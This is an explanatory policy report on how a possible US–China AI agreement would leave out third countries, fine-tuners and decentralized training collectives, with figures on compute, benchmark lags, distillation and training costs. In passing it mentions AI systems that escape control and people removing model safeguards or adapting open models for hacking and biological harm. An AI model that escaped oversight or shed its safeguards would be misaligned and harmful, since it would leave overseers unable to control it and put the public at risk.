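# Third countries, non-state actors and decentralized developers beyond the reach of a US–China AI deal

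## What would a US–China AI deal cover, and who stands outside it?

Most of the companies that build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence are based in the United States and China, whose governments began formal talks about its risks in 2026. Officials and analysts have proposed agreements ranging from a hotline for accidents to limits on the models that companies may train. Any such agreement would bind only those two states, not the other states that build AI, the people who download and adapt published models, or the groups that train models together over the internet.

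On 14 May 2026, while President Trump was meeting President Xi in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", meaning the most powerful ones (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the talks came weeks after the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had exposed major security holes in software, and that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt the financial system.

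Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, so a criminal group could not download it, but it could download a model not far behind. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, two researchers writing in The Wire China after the summit, list DeepSeek-v4 and Kimi-K2.5 from China and gpt-oss and Gemma 4 from the United States as models that anyone can download and run. They estimate that such models trail the best closed ones by a few months. If that lag holds, a protocol that guards only the strongest models delays the spread of their capabilities by a few months.

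### Weights, compute and the frontier

An AI model of this sort is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. A company that keeps the file on its own servers and sells access to it can monitor how customers use the model, refuse some of them, or withdraw it altogether. A company gives up all of those powers if it releases open weights, meaning it publishes the file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Users can then change the model without the developer's knowledge, which makes the developer's safeguards hard to maintain, according to a July 2024 US government report cited by MacCarthy and Schonander. Borders do little to slow the spread of copies. China bans Hugging Face, the main Western site for sharing open models, yet Loke and Casper put the share of models downloaded from it that come from Chinese companies at 41 percent.

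Most people who modify a model start from a base model, a general one that somebody else trained at great cost. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of data. The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters the model uses at each step, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data. Its training needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens needs about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one millionth as much. The numbers are only illustrative, but the ratio explains a good deal of what follows. Governments can hope to list the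 organisations that are able to pay for the first computation. Nobody can list everyone who is able to pay for the second.

The frontier is the set of best models at a given time, and a frontier-adjacent model is close behind. "Close" has no fixed meaning, so the term is useful only if the gap is stated in months, in points on a benchmark (a standard test) or in training compute. A model can be close on one measure and far behind on another. For example, a model a few months behind on general tests may still lack the skill that first worried officials, such as finding flaws in software.

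### What the two governments agreed in 2026

No signed text on AI between the US and Chinese governments had surfaced by early December, although Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The closest to one is a memorandum on preventing crises between the two militaries, which the two sides agreed in September to sign. On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described it as still in progress, slowed by disagreement within the US administration. Trump and Xi were due to meet a fourth time days later, at the G20 summit in Miami, but no outcome is known.

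Both governments have, however, put two things in writing, one of which is a dialogue on AI. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's spokesman did not repeat Bessent's language about a protocol or non-state actors. Negotiators discussed AI in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). These were the first such talks under the Trump administration, but delegations had already met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to that meeting, the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

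The other written commitment is a channel for incidents. After the Washington summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The wording is from a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement also included the channel and the November dialogue, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither side said when the channel would start. It is also unclear which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other, as the Greek news site InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά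 ΤΝ* (2026).

Other results, such as Bessent's May protocol, rest on spoken remarks by American officials. On 20 November, back from Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same day, Bessent described an understanding on military AI, but his wording shifted within one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that picked its own target mid-battle would break the first rule but might well comply with the second, since a human had launched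 the operation.

No written statement from the Shenzhen talks contains this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In the passage of the official Chinese account that Rediff quoted in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That wording is broader and commits no one to a rule about weapons.

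The least firm items are those the two sides have discussed or expect to discuss. US media reported three AI topics for the Beijing summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Loke and Casper, who relay the list, note that neither government had confirmed it. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the new dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is not publicly known whether that exchange took place in Shenzhen.

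Neither government has announced any limit on developing, training or releasing a model, and Trump has consistently spoken against international limits. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", The Korea Times reported in *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). In Shenzhen, hours before he met Xi, he told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. These statements are hard to reconcile with "joint guardrails" a day later, unless he objects only to rules made by many states and not to rules made by two. That reading fits Bessent's remarks in May about writing American best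 practices and values into the arrangement and then rolling them out "to the world". On this view, third countries, meaning all states other than the United States and China, would receive rules they had not helped to write.

The talks have at least survived a dispute. Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing responded by keeping the trade truce in place for now, The Straits Times reported in *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

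### Four types of deal

Proposals for a US–China AI deal differ widely, but most fall into four types. How much outsiders matter depends on the type.

| Type of deal | What the two governments would do | How one could check on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Warn each other of serious accidents, attacks or AI systems that escape control | Poorly: a government can keep an incident to itself |
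| Shared testing practice | Exchange methods for finding dangerous abilities before release, and for reducing them | Little need: each side gains from better tests whatever the other does |
| Limits on release | Stop their companies from publishing, or selling freely, models above some level of danger | Easily for open weights, which anyone can inspect; less easily for private sales |
| Limits on training | Stop their companies from training models above some level of compute or ability | With difficulty: it requires knowledge of what happens inside data centres |

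The two governments have agreed in outline on incident alerts and have discussed shared testing. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, would go no further. They want specialists from both countries to meet regularly and compare what they know about a short list of risks: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures that could wreck critical infrastructure. They want each side to adopt safeguards because it sees their value, without negotiating or trading concessions. They call this "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Their precedent is the 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, without either making his own restraint depend on the other's.

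Other proposals are more ambitious. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, imagines a crisis mechanism in which the two governments also draw red lines, including some around the use of AI by third parties and non-state actors. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities, which comes closest to a limit on training. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the two countries lack the trust for it, and that red lines and release restrictions could come only after a long period of confidence-building.

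The sharpest disagreement is over open weights. Loke and Casper think they are an unusually good place to start, mainly because they make verification easier. Laboratories in each country can download and test the other's open models without permission, so neither side has to trust the other or inspect its data centres. They propose a joint technical working group that might lead to shared standards for high-risk open models and, later, to red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander are happy for experts to discuss how to make open models safer, but they think it would be a mistake to press China to restrict them, because almost all of China's models are open and Beijing would see the pressure as another way of attacking its competitiveness. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, which gives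 it a further reason to refuse.

Loke and Casper seem right that a breach would be easy to see, but by then the weights would be out, and no later agreement could recall them. A limit on release therefore has to work before publication, by requiring developers to pass tests first. American policy was moving the other way. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August, at a closed meeting, the White House told leading American developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, the ones outsiders can most easily obtain, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Officials still test some open models after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has examined DeepSeek's, and a think tank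 close to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 open coding models.

### Why a deal binds only its parties

If the United States and China signed a treaty banning training runs above a certain size, India would not be bound by it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning a state that is not a party, without that state's consent. The rule is older than the Convention, but Articles 34 to 38 are the standard modern statement of it. China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed it without ratifying it, but accepts much of it as customary law.

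Under Article 35, a treaty creates an obligation for a third state only if the parties intend it to and that state accepts the obligation expressly and in writing. Rights are easier to confer. If the two governments offered every country access to their incident alerts, each would be presumed to agree until it indicated otherwise (Article 36). Once a third state has accepted an obligation, the parties generally cannot change or revoke it without that state's agreement (Article 37), which could make joining more attractive to a government that fears the rules will shift later. A treaty rule can also come to bind all states as custom (Article 38), but this normally requires widespread practice by states that believe the law demands it, and nothing in the AI talks is near that point.

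All this concerns written treaties. As far as is publicly known, the Shenzhen understanding on military AI is oral, and it probably does not legally bind even the two governments that reached it.

A treaty of this kind binds states, and it reaches a company or an individual only when a state writes it into domestic law and enforces it. Enforcement can be fast when the state has jurisdiction and the developer still holds the model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same order could have stopped it from distributing more copies but would not have removed those already on foreign computers.

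### The outsiders

An "outsider" is any developer, state or private, that a US–China deal does not bind directly. Not every outsider opposes such a deal. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told APEC leaders in November that the lack of global AI governance was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" for international frameworks. A "holdout" is an outsider that keeps developing or releasing what the deal forbids its parties to develop or release.

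States with their own developers are the most visible group. They include the Gulf monarchies, members of the European Union, Russia, India, South Korea and Japan. Such a state can accept or refuse an obligation, and it alone can make the law on its territory. It can also fund or sponsor a sovereign model to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

Companies in those states answer to their host governments. A French developer, for example, would have no duty to follow a US–China rule until France or the European Union wrote it into law. Governments can regulate such companies fairly easily because they have offices, bank accounts and customers, though the companies can also move. Washington keeps authority over American companies that build abroad, so building there does not make them outsiders. On 20 November, Trump threatened penalties for American companies that put data centres in other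 countries.

Individual fine-tuners are harder to classify as inside or outside a deal, because many of them live in the United States or China. Either government could forbid its residents to remove a model's safeguards, but would have trouble finding those who do it on a home computer or a few rented chips, since that leaves little trace. The criminals and terrorists Bessent had in mind count as fine-tuners if they adapt a model themselves, and otherwise as users of a model somebody else built. All fine-tuners depend on base models that other developers publish. If those releases stopped, fine-tuners would keep the models already in circulation but get no new ones.

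Decentralized collectives aim to remove that dependence. In decentralized training, independent contributors pool their computers over the internet to train one model, possibly a new base model. This differs from distributed training, where a single developer spreads the work over several data centres that it owns or rents and remains answerable for all of them. A collective may have contributors in thirty countries and no headquarters. Each contributor is subject to some state's law, but no single state has authority over the whole run.

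## How much capable AI is held outside the two countries?

Almost any organisation in the world can now have a strong AI model, because Chinese companies publish theirs for download, but very few developers outside the United States and China could train one. National comparisons often blur the difference between having a model and being able to train one, and each of the usual measures (chips, number of large models, test scores, downloads) covers only part of the question.

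### Computing power

Large models need specialised chips, so a country's share of those chips is a rough guide to what its developers could train. Analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million.

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates from customs records and production data that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent in all other countries, which would be roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. An older Epoch AI survey of individual computing clusters, from May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15 percent, and found that Germany, Japan and France now play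 only a marginal role.

China's share is the least reliable of these figures, and an error in it changes the share left for third countries. Federal Reserve staff (2026) who used the cluster data treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems. Smugglers also move chips into China through third countries. Epoch AI estimated this traffic both from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence of their resale inside China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, China would have about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 12 percent of Stanford's world total, which is close to the 10 percent from trade data. At the top of the range, China would have about 17 percent, and some of the difference would come out of the share credited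 to third countries.

The share of AI compute held outside the US and China is smaller when counted by owner than by location. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same data to estimate China's share at about 11 percent, measured by electrical power. The remaining 18 percent or so includes the holdings of other American owners such as SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest AI data centre in the world, so companies and governments in third countries must own well under 18 percent. Counting by owner also leaves out access through rental. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI points out, and a French company can rent American-owned ones.

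Dozens of organisations outside the two countries could obtain enough chips to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", but frontier models take far more. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and real training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that, so 3,000 chips need about three months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI believes the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, from the American company xAI, in February 2025. If the largest runs have since grown 4.6-fold a year, the trend in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), they now exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 300,000 H100-equivalents for three months. That is a tenth of the total in third countries, where the chips have many owners and are mostly busy with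 other work.

Third countries' share of the world's compute may not change much. Europe 2031 projects that in 2031 Europe will hold about 5 percent and other countries apart from the United States and China about 11 percent. Even with a constant share, third countries would have about eleven times as much compute in two years if the world's total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as Stanford HAI estimates it has since 2022. If a deal set its limit at a fixed number of FLOP, more and more outsiders would be able to exceed it.

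### Large models by country

A count of models shows what a country's developers have trained, but the result depends heavily on the threshold for inclusion. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), based on Epoch AI's records, includes systems trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. A training run of that size can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars, so the count includes systems from developers far behind the frontier.

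Stanford's AI Index counts only models it considers notable. For 2025 it lists 50 from the United States and 30 from China, with South Korea third. Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* reports that Stanford raised the Korean count after publication, when it agreed to add models it had left out. Four of the eight are versions of LG's Exaone. National totals this small are weak evidence of relative strength. They also omit many models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP but classed only 156 of them as notable, and its list of notable models excludes later versions made by further training.

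The line at 10²⁵ FLOP is more useful for judging a deal, but few developers publish their training compute. A rough estimate is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters active at each step, which in many recent models is only part of the total. Money Today (2026) reports that Motif 3, the strongest South Korean model in August, has 314 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Its developer would have needed about 128 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. K2 Horizon, from the United Arab Emirates, has 23 billion active parameters and would have needed about 72 trillion. Developers who disclosed the size of their training data in 2025 mostly gave figures between 15 and 40 trillion tokens, so both models probably fall short of the line. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach it with about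 16 trillion.

The most likely exception is the French company Mistral. Its Large 2, released in 2024, has 123 billion parameters, all of them active, and would have crossed 10²⁵ FLOP if it was trained on about 14 trillion tokens. By this estimate, third countries have produced at most a few models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and quite possibly none above 10²⁶. That fits a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, who added up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's notable-model database for each year. In his latest figures, from August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

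Training compute is an imperfect guide to a model's ability, because a developer with better data or methods gets a more capable model from the same amount of compute. Measuring ability directly requires testing the models.

### The best third-country models

The company Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on models from many countries and combines the results in an Intelligence Index from 0 to 100. Version 5.0.1, current in autumn 2026, uses nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to the company's methodology.

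Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, and Raschka (2026) is careful not to mix them. The newest version is much harder for weaker models. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the Emirati model 31 points, apparently on an earlier version, but it scores 17.8 on the current one. The scores below come from LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which copies the index daily and covers models released up to 29 October. LLMBase does not name the version, but its results for Mistral match those in Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, which does name it.

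| Country | Best model | Weights | Parameters (active) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Closed | Undisclosed | 59.4 |
| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 46.0 |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | Open | Not listed | 26.0 |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon | Open | 375 billion (23 billion) | 17.8 |
| South Korea | Motif 3 | Open | 314 billion (13 billion) | None on this version |

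France's best model is 20 points behind the best Chinese open model and 33 behind the American leader. Only six of the 89 scored entries on LLMBase come from outside the United States and China, and the highest of them ranks 55th. Many of the 89 are the same model at different effort settings. Command A+, from the Canadian company Cohere, scores 6.2 points. No Japanese, Indian or Russian model has a score.

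South Korea needs a separate estimate because its models' reported scores come from an older version of the Artificial Analysis index. Edaily reported that on 26 August Artificial Analysis declared the country a clear third in the world behind the United States and China, based on scores of 47 for Motif 3 and 42 for Upstage's Solar Pro 4. Edaily gives the version in use that month as 4.1.1. For comparison, the American leader, Claude Opus 5, had 63.1 in LLMBase's list from the summer, and Willison (2026) recorded 52 for Qwen3.8 27B, a small Chinese model that now scores 20.1 on the new version. If the order held, Motif 3 would score somewhere in the teens, near K2 Horizon and behind Mistral Large 4.

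The index tests mainly in English, so it probably underrates models built for Korean or Arabic. None of its nine tests is dedicated to hacking or biological weapons, the abilities that led Washington and Beijing to negotiate. Its overall score is an average, which can also hide uneven abilities. Raschka breaks Mistral Large 4's score into about 41 for office work, 32 for general knowledge, 19 for coding and 13 for science. Coding is probably the closest of these to finding flaws in software, and the model is worse at it than its overall score suggests.

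### The gap in months

A gap in benchmark points doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best open models trailed the best closed one by 6 points in April, on the version of the benchmark then in use. The gap is now 13 points on a harder version, so comparing the two figures can't show whether it has grown. For judging a deal, it is better to measure the gap in months, because the benefit of a rule that delays outsiders is the time it gains.

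Epoch AI's measurements for 2026 put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese open models on cyber tasks. Both figures mostly reflect how long Chinese companies take to publish models comparable to recent American ones. They do not measure how long France or South Korea would need to build such models.

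Release dates give a minimum for that second lag. Mistral Large 4 came out on 29 October and scores 26.0 points. The Chinese company Z.ai had passed that score by 18 August with the release of GLM-5.3, which scores 31.7. Mistral was therefore at least ten weeks behind the best Chinese open models. If those models were four months behind the American ones, Mistral was at least six months behind the American ones. The lag may well be longer, because LLMBase has no current scores for many older models. For example, Kimi K3 dates from 16 July but is listed only at its lowest effort setting.

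The other countries lag by similar amounts. K2 Horizon, released on 3 September, scores slightly below MiniMax M3, a Chinese model released on 1 June, so it is at least three months behind China and about seven behind the United States. In August, Motif 3 still scored 6 points below GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June according to Epoch AI, so it was at least two months behind China and about six behind the United States.

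The best third-country models are therefore at least six or seven months behind American ones, though a single release can change that estimate considerably. Before the October preview of Large 4, Mistral's best model on the current index was Medium 3.5, with 5 points. For cyber tasks, adding two or three months to the Institute's range gives a lag of roughly six to ten months, assuming that third-country models trail Chinese ones by as much in hacking as in general tests. All these estimates count from the date of an American release, so they understate how far every outsider trails the models that companies hold back, such as Mythos.

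### Downloads

Developers in third countries also publish models, but most downloads are of models made elsewhere. Loke and Casper put Chinese companies' share of Hugging Face downloads at 41 percent, which leaves 59 percent for everyone else, including American companies and individual uploaders. The imbalance is greater among the largest models. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists twelve open models with more than 150 billion parameters, all of them Chinese.

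Several American specialists expect the Chinese share to grow. After Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, told a panel that much of the world would probably, at the margin, come to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*). Emily Weinstein, of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, added that China often supplies the infrastructure too, free or at a much lower price.

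Download counts are only a loose measure of popularity. An automated system may download the same file a thousand times, while a ministry needs only one download to possess a model and copy it to every computer it owns. The counts also favour small models, which more people can run, and a model's country of origin doesn't indicate where its users are.

### Possessing a model and being able to train one

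Possession of advanced AI is already largely beyond the two governments' control because there are too many holders. Anyone with enough storage can keep a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model in the table.

Running it is slightly harder. At one byte per parameter the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 35 H100s. A university or a medium-sized company can rent that many. A person at home can run a smaller Chinese model, Qwen3.8 27B, which occupies about 14 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter and fits on a good gaming card. It still scores higher than K2 Horizon, the best model the Emirates has published. Computing power does limit how many copies a user can run at once, which matters for any large-scale use, such as attacking thousands of targets in parallel.

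The claim fails for training. The developers in third countries with a documented score on either version of the index are Mistral, the Emirati institute behind K2 Horizon, Cohere, and four South Korean companies: Motif, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG. Others surely exist, and some may be stronger than their public record. But few outsiders could train a model even six months behind the frontier. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models, the rest of the world would keep existing ones that score about 46 points, but new ones would have to come from developers whose best score so far is 26.

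## How does an outsider come to have a near-frontier model?

An outsider can adapt someone else's released model, train a model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation), or train one from scratch. Many developers combine these methods. The computing for one training run can cost less than a restaurant meal or more than a billion dollars, and the cheap runs depend on models that American and Chinese companies paid to create.

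### Adapting a released model

To adapt a base model, a developer downloads the weights, collects examples of the behaviour it wants and continues training the model on them. The model predicts each token in an example from the tokens before it, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct attempts. Companies use this method to make "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

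Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that a single improvement in this later training is usually worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from a training run ten times larger. A skilled outsider can therefore improve a base model some way beyond what its developer achieved, although most released models have already had some of this training. Broad knowledge is harder to add because it takes far more data.

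Chips are a modest obstacle to fine-tuning a model. Ordinary fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 15 H100s for a model with 72 billion parameters and about 560 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need much less memory. Loke and Casper, in The Wire China, cite research in which people with varying expertise and small compute budgets improved open models, including for harmful uses in biology and hacking.

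Companies that could afford alternatives also build on released models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were making products on top of Chinese models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the legal-services firm Harvey among the American users of Chinese models. Once a developer has downloaded a released model, it no longer depends on the US or China to keep using it, but it depends on them again each time it wants a better one to build on.

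### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The student is often a released base model. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, having another OpenAI model translate them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The case comes from *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

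Distillation saves compute because the student learns from the teacher's answers what would otherwise take much more training. Epoch AI gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 percent of the compute. Like most such figures, the 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

The teacher model also roughly limits the abilities that distillation can produce. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce the abilities of a 10²⁵ model with less compute, but not those of a 10²⁶ model. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

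Sources disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts, and that converging test scores don't prove distillation caused the convergence.

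The timing gives some reason to doubt Washington's view. SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities put the best Chinese model 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and 3 points behind in January 2025. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic reported, 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba, ran from April to June 2026. The reported campaigns can't explain why the gap had nearly closed a year earlier, though undisclosed earlier distillation may well have helped.

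An outsider can train its model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, and its access is more secure if the teacher is open. The company behind a closed model can cut off a customer, and in June Washington ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its strongest models. A developer in Paris or Bangalore can run a Chinese open model as a teacher on its own chips, where nobody can cut off its access.

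### Training from scratch

A developer that starts from scratch has to gather and clean trillions of tokens of text, run many small experiments to choose a design, and then keep thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. After this pre-training, the developer does the same later training that adapters do.

A developer's skill greatly affects how much it must spend on compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. They estimate that the most efficient large developer needed about 60 times less compute than small developers for the same test score. Even within one company, some models used compute 41 times more efficiently than others. An inexperienced outsider may therefore need far more chips than the published figures for a good training run suggest.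 Data can be expensive too. Epoch AI puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars.

This route needs no permission from another developer, but it needs the most chips. American companies design most of the suitable ones, and allied economies, above all Taiwan, manufacture them. Rented chips often have an American owner too. At the frontier, it is hard to make up for a lack of chips with better methods. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to the amount of compute.

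### What the runs cost

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D allows a rough comparison of training compute (C), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to predict the token and about four to work out the correction. Idle parameters do no arithmetic, so N counts only the parameters used for each token, which is all of them in a dense model but only some in a mixture of experts.

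DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Counting only the active parameters gives a training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all of them would give about 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put V3 above the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold. The total parameter count still determines how much memory the model needs.

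The estimates below assume that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. For the Shanghai project, they also assume 2,000 tokens per example and one pass through the data.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 6 | $13 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B from scratch | 8 × 10²³ | 560,000 | $1.1 million |
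| DeepSeek-V3 from scratch | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $4.6 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B from scratch | 8 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 million | $11 million |
| A frontier run in 2026 | 10²⁷ | 690 million | $1.4 billion |

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, on a version of the H100 made for China, and cost $5.6 million, so the method's estimate for V3 is about a fifth too low. The compute figures for the two Qwen models follow Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

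The Shanghai researchers' further training used roughly a millionth of the compute that Alibaba had used to train the same model. The comparison would hardly change if they made five passes through the data or if the assumed length of the examples were wrong. The larger sums are minimums because they cover only the final training run. DeepSeek's figure, for instance, left out its earlier research and experiments.

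### How fast the required compute falls

These prices go out of date quickly because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, which is how fast the minimum compute needed to train a model to an already achieved ability falls. Catch-up progress is the kind that matters for outsiders.

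The standard low estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, for models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the confidence interval for the halving time as 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold.

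Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and fitted

ability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). With their values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, the factor is about 6. But k rests on just 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. One generation implies 4 times a year and another 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

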